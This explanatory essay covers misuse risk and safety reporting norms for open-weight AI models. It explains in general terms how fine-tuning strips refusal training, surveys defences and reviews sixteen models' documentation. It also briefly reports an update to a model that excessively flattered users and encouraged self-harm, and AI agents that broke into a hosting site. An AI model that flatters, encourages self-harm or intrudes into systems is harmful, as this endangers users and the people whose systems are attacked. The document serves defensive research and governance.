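# Safety reporting for open-weight AI models and the management of misuse risk

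## What open weights change about misuse and safeguards

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, copy it, share it and change it. A closed model's weights stay on servers the developer controls, and customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are closed, while DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight.

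Open-source software lets anyone inspect, rebuild and reuse the whole program. An open-source model would therefore need to include its training code and data (or at least a good description of the data) as well as its weights. News reports tend to call all downloadable models open source, but many open-weight developers publish neither the code nor the data, and some attach licences that limit use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 as restricted. These differences matter little for misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, because the weights are all a person needs to misuse a model and a licence will not stop someone who is planning fraud.

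Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It takes far less data and computing power than the original training, so a small insurer can adapt a general model to its own claims files. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, because a model trained on enough examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers will start to answer such requests helpfully. This use of fine-tuning is the most studied form of tampering, which is changing a released model's weights so that it loses safeguards or gains harmful abilities.

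Developers usually publish documents alongside a model. The model card describes how the developer made the model, how well it performs and what its limits are. A technical report gives researchers similar information in more detail. Some companies also have a safety framework, a separate policy for all their models that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight developers should report more about the safeguards they use.

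### Safeguards that need a server

Most of what a closed provider does against misuse depends on one fact: every request passes through its machines.

A provider that hosts a model can log requests, look for suspicious patterns across weeks of them, and connect those patterns to a customer whose identity it has checked. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the requests never leave that computer, so the developer cannot monitor them.

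Filters fail to stop misuse for a different reason, which is that the user decides whether to run them. An input filter is a separate program that screens a request before the model processes it, and an output filter screens the answer before the user gets it. Developers can publish filters alongside open weights, as Alibaba has with Qwen3Guard and IBM has with Granite Guardian. These filters still help an honest company avoid accidents in a product it is building, but a malicious user leaves them out.

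A closed provider that catches someone breaking its acceptable use policy can ban their account, although that person may open another under a different name. An open-weight developer cannot cut off access this way because a downloaded model runs without an account. It can state which uses it forbids and may be able to sue people who violate its policy.

Open weights limit a provider's ability to correct its mistakes by patching or withdrawing a model, as Casper and colleagues illustrate by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Had anyone found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked everyone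 to switch, but it could not have forced them to. A developer can also take down the download page. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers this worthwhile because it slows the model's spread, although existing copies still work.

Developers commonly train models to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights themselves, so the safeguard remains when someone downloads the model. However, fine-tuning also changes the weights and can usually reverse refusal training cheaply.

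Closed models can also be misused. People find prompts that get around refusals, and some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which researchers have used to strip safeguards from closed models. But the provider can detect some of this and respond. People have also misused open-weight models at scale. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

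### Five categories that keep a role

Casper and colleagues sort techniques that do not depend on a server into five categories. To qualify, a technique must use machine learning methods, apply to open-weight releases and not be trivial to disable. The last condition excludes filters bundled with a model.

Training data curation, or filtering, means removing harmful material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. For example, a developer might run a classifier over its web text and discard documents about making pathogens more dangerous. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and teaches it to withhold that knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the training, whereas an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model never learned. However, a filter that catches nearly every dangerous document will also discard a good deal of harmless biology. In some fields,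 the harmful and useful knowledge are much the same. Finding a software flaw to repair it takes the same skills as finding one to exploit it. Filtering also does not prevent a user from pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt and asking questions about it.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later tampering less effective. In one version, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful examples during training and adjusts the weights until that fine-tuning has little effect. A related technique, unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge the model already has. With enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any safeguard, including these, so Casper and colleagues set the goal of making harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Early experimental results on how onerous current methods make it are not encouraging.

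A tampering evaluation tests what a model can do after someone has modified it to be harmful. Ordinary safety tests prompt the model as released, so they don't measure what it could do after an attacker modifies it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it the way an attacker might, measured the result, and published a separate paper about it. Such evaluations help developers decide whether to release a model, though they don't directly protect anyone. UK AISI lists data curation and audits in which examiners have full access to the model, including the freedom to fine-tune it, among the most important techniques for open weights.

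Staged deployment means widening access step by step before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes an example from August 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai judged its new model GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had roughly the powers of a closed provider during those two weeks, but lost them once the weights were out. The company acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

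The last category, model provenance, covers methods for identifying a model found in use and tracing what it was derived from. For example, if a model advertised for writing scam emails appears on a download site under an unfamiliar name, an investigator can compare its weights with those of known models and establish that it is a fine-tuned copy of a particular release. Developers can make this easier by planting a watermark, a hidden statistical signature, in the weights, although heavy modification can erase it. A more ambitious idea is proof of training, a cryptographic record that would let a developer demonstrate, for example, that it excluded a certain kind of data. For today's large models, this still requires too much computation to be practical.

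Of these five measures, curation and tamper-resistant training make misuse harder. Staged deployment and provenance mostly produce information about how people use a model, staged deployment before the release and provenance after it. Tampering evaluations do a little of both. None of the five restores what the provider loses by publishing the weights.

### Benefits, and risk compared with what

Nobody would publish weights if safeguards were the only consideration, but there are good reasons to do it. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best available. Outsiders can test an open model as extensively as they like without the developer's permission. Open weights also help competition, because a company that can run a good model itself does not have to buy from one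 of a few providers.

Open weights also give organisations local control. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, notes that an organisation can host an open model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer, and can rely on it not to change or disappear. This can matter a great deal in an emergency. When AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, guardrails stopped closed American models from helping with the investigation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from Z.ai, instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, sees the episode as support for openness in general, arguing that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls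 this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

The risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow is usually called marginal risk. It is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights, minus the expected harm if it does not. The second quantity is never zero, because criminals already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools, closed models and all the open models released so far.

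Estimates of the risk added by a new open model depend on the baseline. Compared with closed models of equal ability, it adds no new capability, but it makes that capability available without monitoring, filters or bans. Compared with the previous open model, it adds only the improvement. The second comparison can make every release in a long series look harmless, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next, even though the total risk still grows. Anyone who claims that a release has low marginal risk should therefore say what they compared it with. Casper and colleagues say that it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

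### How far behind open models are

Marginal risk depends partly on how far open models lag behind the closed frontier. This lag also gives defenders time. If the best closed model can break into a certain kind of network today, an open model will probably be able to do so some months from now, and the people who run such networks can repair them in the meantime.

UK AISI's July comparison puts open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. It covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation, at levels from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The second is the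 cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack on its own. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. Its lag on this test must therefore be more than seven months, and the headline estimate fits GLM-5.2 better. UK AISI treats the cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks and the ranges have no active defenders. Still, it is reasonably clear that the gap is narrowing, since the institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025.

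The gap may not stay narrow. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI has recorded, and the institute cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Later that July, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. In October, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based the estimate in its title on a comparison of GLM-5.3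 with the leading closed models.

For capability in general, the lag looks shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. The extra month is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from about 155 to 166, which is wider than the whole gap.

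Casper and colleagues put the lag between open and closed models at 6 to 12 months, based on sources from 2024 and 2025. For general capability, that estimate now looks too long. A shorter lag would, if anything, strengthen their argument that open models could soon reach the danger thresholds that closed developers say they are approaching.

The most recent count, from December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a different general index and measures how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November and had grown to 93 days by the December count, because a lag measured this way grows every day until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may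 have reached these scores sooner with private models, in which case the lag behind the best models in existence is longer than any of these figures.

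## The argument for shared reporting norms, and the objections to it

A reporting norm is a shared expectation about which safety practices a developer describes at release, and in what detail. Open-weight developers do not have one. When Casper and colleagues read the documentation of sixteen models, most of it had little or nothing on the five categories of safeguard, and they concluded that the field needs norms of transparent reporting as well as better techniques. UK AISI also wants open reporting. Neither lays the argument out premise by premise, but most of the pieces are there, and in order they run as follows:

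1. Nobody can recall a released model, so the developer has to do its risk work before release, which is also the best time for someone else to check it.
2. Outsiders can test the weights, but they cannot easily work out from them which data the developer removed, what that cost, or what it tried without success.
3. The methods are immature, and improving them depends on comparing developers' results.
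4. Everyone benefits from that knowledge, while each developer bears the cost of reporting alone, so without a norm developers will report too little.

All of this assumes that people misuse open models. The evidence for that is good, though it is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

### The record of misuse

The clearest record concerns synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, which runs Europe's largest hotline against such imagery, reports 8,029 criminal AI-generated images and videos for 2025 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The total rose by only 14%, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders seem to have moved from pictures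 to video, and the foundation's analysts say they have seen this happen, although they do not record it.

These counts depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, so a 260-fold rise in the videos they found does not mean that offenders made 260 times as many. The counts also don't show which model produced each file. The link to open models comes from what analysts observe. Developers released several open video models in 2025, and offenders immediately began using them. In 2024, the foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* had already named free, open-source software as the apparent source of many of the deepfake videos it saw. The foundation attributes this to open models running offline, where moderators cannot see how they are used.

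For text models, the usual evidence is the number of shared models that have been altered to remove safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number on Hugging Face at about 7,000. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on the same site. The newest count, in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), runs to March 2026. It includes 3,471 original altered models among 12,360 related repositories, most of which are copies. The three counts use different methods and probably treat copies differently, so they do not show a trend.

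The counts are also weaker evidence of harm than the hotline's figures, because a crime novelist or a security tester may want a model that never refuses, and downloading one is not misuse. They do establish that removing safeguards from open models is routine.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It says that misuse incidents have grown steeply, above all cyber attacks and sexual imagery, and that powerful open-weight models played a part in many of them. This is a summary of expert opinion, and it does not establish how many of those incidents would have happened anyway with other tools.

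### Why the risk work comes first

Both UK AISI and Casper et al. state that an open release is irreversible. UK AISI adds that testing the worst a maliciously fine-tuned model could do is a crucial step for such releases. Together, these points imply fairly directly that the developer has to do this testing before release.

The claim that outsiders can best check the work before release is partly a reconstruction, although UK AISI says that audits should inform release decisions. The claim seems right, because testers can get a release delayed if they find a serious problem beforehand, but can only publish a warning if they find it afterwards.

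Developers normally publish a model card on the same day as the weights, when the release can no longer be undone. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to show the evidence to someone before release. It supports publishing the evidence at release only indirectly, because a company that knows it will have to describe its tampering evaluation has some motive to run one. The strength of that motive depends on whether anyone objects when the description is missing.

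Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers alone currently decide whether their models are safe to release. OpenAI concluded from its tampering evaluation of gpt-oss that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have had good grounds for thinking their models safe, but the public has to take their word for it. The UK government plans to let designated bodies test whether models can generate sexual imagery of children, but the Internet Watch Foundation notes that companies have no legal duty to test their systems before release or to share the results.

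### What outsiders cannot learn from the weights

One possible objection is that open weights make developers' reports unnecessary, because any competent laboratory can download the model and test it.

Testing a model gives good evidence of what it can do, but much weaker evidence of what its developer did. If a laboratory finds that a model knows very little virology, the developer may have filtered the training data, or the data may have contained little virology to begin with. If the model knows a great deal, the developer may have done nothing, or may have spent months on a filter that failed. The difference is important to another company planning a filter, but the weights look much the same either way.

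Failed attempts are the hardest for others to learn about and can be the most expensive to repeat. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may find out only at the end of a long training run that its filter did not work, and may have to retrain the model from scratch. Other developers can avoid the same mistake only if someone tells them about it. Proof of training might one day confirm that a developer excluded certain data, but it would not reveal the versions the developer abandoned.

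According to UK AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering harmful content, but the public does not know the details of current methods, how the companies evaluate them or how well they work. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering took. The general contrast between weights that anyone can test and a process that nobody outside can see is a reconstruction from these two sources. Some projects are exceptions because they publish their datasets and the code used to clean them, but the premise is hard to dispute for the large commercial releases.

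### Comparing methods that are still new

UK AISI calls the field new and expects open reporting to be key to building it into a science. Casper and colleagues agree, and give an example of the problems that arise without it. Several studies have found that filtering a model's training data sharply reduces its knowledge of dangerous biology, but one version of filtering tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter. To find out which details, developers would want to compare how much material each of them removed, at what stage of training and at what cost, but model cards often lack this information, so the next developer has to guess.

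Researchers outside the companies can make some progress without developers' reports by training two smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing them. UK AISI did work of this kind with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. But it is hard to tell from such experiments whether the results hold for the largest models, which tend to learn more from each example and may therefore need more thorough filtering. Most of the evidence on this can come only from the companies that train such models.

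Reports also have to be comparable, which is a reason to want a shared norm as well as more openness. Researchers measure the effort of an attack in training steps, tokens (the small units of text a model processes), computing power or human labour. If one developer reports that its safeguard survived 500 training steps and another that breaking its safeguard took two days, a reader cannot tell which safeguard is stronger, even if both reports are candid.

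A more serious problem is that better methods do not reduce misuse unless developers adopt them. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They consider the science comparatively mature for child sexual abuse imagery. The main difficulties there are getting developers to standardise and adopt existing methods, and making safeguards survive later modification.

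This is a problem for the argument above, because pooling knowledge would help least with the best-documented kind of misuse. Reporting could still help for a different reason. If developers of image models were expected to state what they did to remove abusive material from their data, a company that did nothing would have to admit it or leave an obvious gap in its report. This would work only if a hosting site, a customer or a regulator acted on the admission or the gap.

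### A collective good with a private cost

Casper and colleagues describe the science of managing open-weight risks as a collective good that will take collective effort, and say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards. The idea that each developer alone bears the cost of reporting is a reconstruction based on standard economics, not a claim they make.

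Suppose there are ten developers, each safety report takes three weeks of staff time, and each report saves every other developer one week. If all ten report, each spends three weeks and saves nine, for a net gain of six. A company that stays silent while the other nine report gains all nine weeks, and a company that reports while the rest stay silent loses three. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the others do, but if they all stay silent, they all miss out on the six-week gain. A norm can change this by penalizing silence, for example through a worse reputation or lost customers.

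How well this describes real developers depends on how much reporting would hurt them competitively. Bengio and colleagues think that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". If that were true of safety reports in general, we would expect developers to publish more of them. But Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could easily include a full account of how a company assembled and cleaned its training data. Their example of low-risk sharing is a common filter for things like bioweapon protocols, which no developer wants in its data anyway. Sharing that filter gives a rival little advantage, whereas explaining how a company chose several trillion words of good text could give a rival a large one.

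Reporting can also make a developer look bad. A developer that reports a failed safeguard will seem more careless than one that says nothing, even if the silent one never tried a safeguard. A shared norm would help with this problem in particular, because readers would start to hold silence against a company too.

Shared reporting norms would also help researchers who study misuse. In his talk, Casper complained that thin reporting makes it hard to connect developers' choices with the harms that follow. If several video models came out in the same year with different filtering, and offenders mostly used two of them, that would be a clue about which filtering works. Nobody can look for such a pattern now, because too few developers describe their filtering.

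### Unproven risk, and openness by default

Critics of restrictions on open models often argue that nobody has shown how much risk these models add. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, holds that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models materially raised catastrophic risk. It recommends that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when the risk is unacceptable and no less burdensome measure would reduce it.

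The commentary's factual claims are somewhat dated, since it appeared in August 2025, well before the large jumps in cyber ability in spring 2026. But the critics still have a point about catastrophic harm. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 with Casper as its first author, states that developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as credible, but as its title implies, none has happened yet.

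Abuse imagery is different because the harm is already happening and offenders have a clear reason to prefer models that run offline. The objection that they would otherwise use older open models may hold for still images, but it is less convincing for video, where the surge came in the same year as the new open models.

The better reply is that uncertainty about risk is a much stronger reason not to ban a release than not to report on it. If we don't know how much a release adds to the risk, we need the results of tampering evaluations, among other things, to find out. One could use this reply to demand paperwork about any technology, but it works for open-weight models because the release is irreversible and the developer already has much of the information.

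The AI Frontiers commentary supports openness by default but also accepts a good deal of reporting. If necessary, it would require frontier developers to get third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or UK AISI, and document a considered release decision. It finds few compelling objections to this "minimum level of transparency", and suggests that early warning would help governments avoid crude restrictions later.

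Some disagreement remains about how safety reports will be used. Several American states have tried to make developers liable for what third parties do with their models, so openness advocates have reason to worry that a developer that documents a weakness may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. A legislature that wants candid reports would have to give the developers who write them at least some protection.

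### Whether readers can trust the reports

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose combining fuller model cards with standard acceptable use policies and licences written for AI models. They concede that the proposal is limited because developers describe themselves favourably, but answer that selective disclosure becomes harder when all three documents have to agree. This is not very persuasive, because the same company writes all three. Their suggestions of third-party audits, checks by hosting sites and benchmarks run by the wider community are stronger.

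Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims, a benefit that Chae and colleagues do not mention. If a developer reports that its model still fails a biology test after a given amount of harmful fine-tuning, any laboratory with the hardware can repeat the experiment. Such checks seem to be needed. Papers on tamper-resistant training often report that a defence withstands thousands of harmful examples, yet Casper and colleagues find that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Steps and examples are different units, so the gap is hard to measure exactly, but independent testers have consistently judged the defences to be weaker than their inventors did.

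Claims about removed data are much harder to check. Under a sensible norm, readers would therefore give most weight to results that outsiders can reproduce and treat a company's description of its data filtering as testimony. That testimony is still useful if it is specific, because a company takes a bigger risk by making a specific false statement than by making a vague true one.

A related worry is safetywashing, which means presenting work or figures as safety progress when they do not make a system safer. A developer can do this without writing anything false, for example by reporting an excellent refusal rate for the model as released when an attacker will fine-tune the refusals away first. Chae and colleagues reply that disclosure should aim at substantive safety outcomes, not lists of metrics. They are right, but somebody has to choose the outcomes, and a badly chosen norm could make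 things worse by giving every developer the same easy requirement to meet. For open-weight models, the first requirement is that safety results cover the model after tampering. Developers could then no longer report only the released model's refusal rate, but they could still test tampering with a weak attack.

### Whether disclosure does any good

The oldest objection comes from law. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform or help the people they are meant for. As Chae and colleagues summarise the case, nutrition labels and privacy notices impose costs on those who must write them, crowd out more useful information, weaken competition, and widen the gap between more and less educated people.

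Chae and colleagues respond that these findings concern ordinary consumers, whereas the readers of model documentation are technically capable. This response is mostly right. The argument for reporting norms holds even if the public reads none of the documentation, as long as perhaps a few hundred people at other developers, universities and government institutes read it closely, and those people have asked for the information. A voluntary norm also differs from a legal mandate, and Chae and colleagues warn that more burdensome rules may follow if voluntary measures fail.

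But not every reader of a model card is an expert. A two-person company that builds a tutoring app on an open model is also a downstream developer, and may understand a tampering evaluation no better than most people understand a privacy notice. Crowding out is a problem even for experts, who, like consumers, can miss the one important number in a hundred pages. Chae and colleagues accept this and advise against overloading model cards with disclosure items. A reporting norm should probably begin with a few facts that other developers would act on.

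One difficulty for the argument is that no study found so far shows that better reporting reduces misuse. Chae and colleagues (2026) list the effect of governance measures on misuse as an open question. They propose tracking models with more and less complete documentation over time to compare how often people misuse them, and running controlled experiments on how downstream developers behave. They admit that causation would be hard to establish.

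It would be hard to test whether shared reporting norms reduce misuse. Careful companies probably write better reports and also build safer models, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that reporting makes models safer. Popular models attract more misuse simply because more people have them. Most misuse of a downloaded model happens on a private computer, where researchers can't count it.

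The case for reporting norms therefore rests on the reasoning above, which requires five steps: developers report, others learn from the reports, someone builds a better safeguard, developers adopt it, and attackers find it too much trouble to remove. Each step is plausible, but the last two look weak at present. Limited reporting also makes the effect harder to study, but that difficulty is not evidence that the effect exists.

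### Small developers, researchers and attackers

A norm that sets the same reporting requirements for every developer favours large companies, which can give the work to a documentation team, over university groups and six-person start-ups, which have no such team. Chae and colleagues reply that disclosure imposes little burden compared with restrictions on how people may use a model, and they suggest scaling the requirements with a model's capability.

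The burden depends on what the norm requires. Recording which data was removed takes an afternoon if the developer kept notes. A serious tampering evaluation requires specialists, hardware and suitable harmful data, and for a small team it could cost more than the fine-tuning that produced the model. A norm could require developers only to report what they did, and "we did not test this" could count as a complete answer. That answer takes one sentence to write and still tells readers something. Requiring developers to run the tests is much more expensive and makes sense only for the most capable models. However, AI Frontiers warns that exempting small models creates an abrupt jump in obligations at the threshold, and that open developers who cross it may face rules written with closed models in mind.

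Some researchers fear that governance requirements will discourage open science. Chae and colleagues answer that explicit rules reduce legal uncertainty, and that standard disclosures make models easier to compare and results easier to reproduce. Researchers would benefit from a norm that covers only information, but less from one that also adds new limits on use, as Chae and colleagues propose. Some developers already discourage research themselves. Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. A reporting norm could cover this with very little extra work by having each developer state whether outsiders may test its safeguards without fear of a lawsuit.

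The last objection is that a detailed report may help an attacker, and some details clearly could. From a precise list of the documents a developer removed from the training data, an attacker would know what to put back, and a full recipe from a successful tampering evaluation would save weeks of work. Other details would help very little, such as the share of the data removed, the computing power spent on filtering, or the model's score after a stated amount of fine-tuning. Other developers most need these figures for comparison, so a public norm can include them and leave out the recipes.

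Developers could send the sensitive remainder to a government institute in confidence, much as AI Frontiers suggests for evaluation findings. That would give someone outside the company a chance to catch a dangerous release in time. It would do less for the science, because rival developers would learn nothing unless the institute published a summary. Many of the leading open-weight developers are also Chinese, and they seem unlikely to send their most sensitive test results to the US or UK government. Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, call the management of open-weight risks an area of mutual interest between countries. But agreeing on research priorities is much easier than exchanging the results of dangerous experiments, and a norm that relied on such exchanges would probably leave out some of the most widely used models.

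## A close reading of sixteen models' documentation

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and model cards of sixteen open-weight models to support their call for reporting norms. They recorded how much each developer had written about each of the five categories of safeguard.

### Choosing the models and rating the documents

Ten of the sixteen are language models. Casper and colleagues chose them using Hugging Face's download statistics for 15 October 2025. Among organisations that had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) in 2025, they took the ten with the most all-time downloads and picked each one's most downloaded model from that year. When several sizes of a model share one report, as Qwen3's do, they treated the family as a single entry. Taking one model per organisation keeps a prolific developer from filling the list, which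 includes GSAI-ML, the academic group behind LLaDA-8B, as well as OpenAI and Google.

The other six models generate images or video. Two 2025 studies, by Hawkins and colleagues and by Kamachee and colleagues, had identified them as common tools for making deepfakes. Casper and colleagues count five image and video models in their text but list six in their table. The extra one is Stable Video Diffusion. They found nothing relevant in its documentation, so the slip changes the number of cells in the table but not the number of mentions.

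The rating has four levels: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, and a dedicated section or paper. Only writing about safety counts, so a developer gets no credit for explaining how it cleaned its data to improve the model's mathematics. Casper and colleagues call the exercise qualitative and warn readers not to use it as a scorecard. They do not report whether more than one person rated each document.

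### Nine filled cells out of eighty

Rating sixteen models in five categories gives 80 cells, of which only nine contain anything. Eight of those nine concern training data curation. The table below groups the models to which Casper and colleagues gave the same ratings.

| Models | Training data curation | Tampering evaluations | Tamper-resistant training, staged deployment, model provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
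| **Language models** | | | |
| Granite-3.3 (IBM) | Dedicated section | No mention | No mention |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Paragraph | Dedicated paper | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano (NVIDIA), Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Paragraph | No mention | No mention |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), EXAONE-Deep (LG), LLaDA-8B (GSAI-ML), GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | No mention | No mention | No mention |
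| **Image and video models** | | | |
| FLUX (Black Forest Labs), Wan2.x (Alibaba) | 1–3 sentences | No mention | No mention |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI), HunyuanVideo (Tencent), LTX-Video (Lightricks) | No mention | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten language models come with some description of safety-related curation. Only OpenAI reported tampering evaluations, in its separate paper on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. None of the sixteen models' developers wrote about tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance. For half the models, including DeepSeek-R1, the documentation describes none of these practices.

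The image and video models do worse on curation, which is mentioned in the documentation for only two of the six. This is probably the most worrying part of the table, because offenders already use such models to make abusive imagery, and removing that imagery from training data is one of the better understood safeguards. A developer that had removed it could easily have said so.

Casper and colleagues consider three explanations for the gaps: developers do not use these techniques, they use them without reporting it, or effective methods do not exist yet. The table alone does not show which is right.

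### The fullest entry: Granite-3.3

IBM's Granite-3.3 has the highest rating for data curation, so it should show what good reporting currently looks like. However, the report that Casper and colleagues cite for it, IBM's *Granite 3.0 Language Models* (2024), describes an earlier family of models, which IBM (2024) announced on 21 October 2024. They probably cited the older report because the project page, IBM's *Granite 3.3 Language Models*, lists the newer model's own paper as coming soon. IBM may well have kept the same filters between versions, but readers can't confirm that from the older report.

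Casper and colleagues do not identify the passage behind each rating. The most likely one here is a six-sentence passage headed "HAP and Malware Filtering". HAP stands for hateful, abusive or profane language. For ordinary text, IBM ran a detector that scores individual sentences, and dropped documents that exceeded "a certain threshold". For code, it made a list of offensive keywords, counted their occurrences in each file, including comments, and dropped files with too many. It also scanned its datasets with ClamAV, an antivirus program, to remove malware.

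A separate IBM paper, *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024), explains the purpose of the HAP filter more clearly. A model that learns from uncivil text may produce uncivil text, which is unsuitable for business use. That is a good reason to filter, but it has little to do with dangerous knowledge. The filter might remove an angry post about a football referee, but it would pass a calmly worded protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible.

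Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains can build more durable safeguards into a model, but that filtering for simpler traits such as toxicity does not. The highest curation rating in their table therefore seems to belong to a kind of filtering that they would not expect to hold up well against tampering.

The malware scan is more relevant to misuse, because a model that has seen less malicious code may be worse at writing it. However, IBM also generated cybersecurity training data from public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques, threat reports and other security sources. Defenders and attackers both need a model that understands this material, and neither passage shows the combined effect of removing malware and adding security data on the model's ability to attack a system.

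### What a researcher would still need to know about Granite

The most obvious missing number is the HAP threshold, which a developer would have to guess to copy the filter. A strict threshold would discard court transcripts and novels that contain a few slurs, while a lax one would leave most of the abuse in place.

The six-sentence passage also omits how much text IBM removed, how much computing power this took, and the detector's error rate. IBM selected documents in twelve languages, but the passage doesn't specify how many of those languages the detector can handle. Nor does it compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data, which would show whether the filter had any effect.

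IBM refers readers to an earlier paper, *Granite Code Models* (2024), for details of how it processed code. That paper explains the keyword list in almost the same words and adds that IBM replaced personal details such as names, email addresses and passwords with placeholders. It also omits the threshold and the amount removed. According to both papers, the threshold came from a distributional analysis and manual inspection of files, so IBM presumably chose a specific number.

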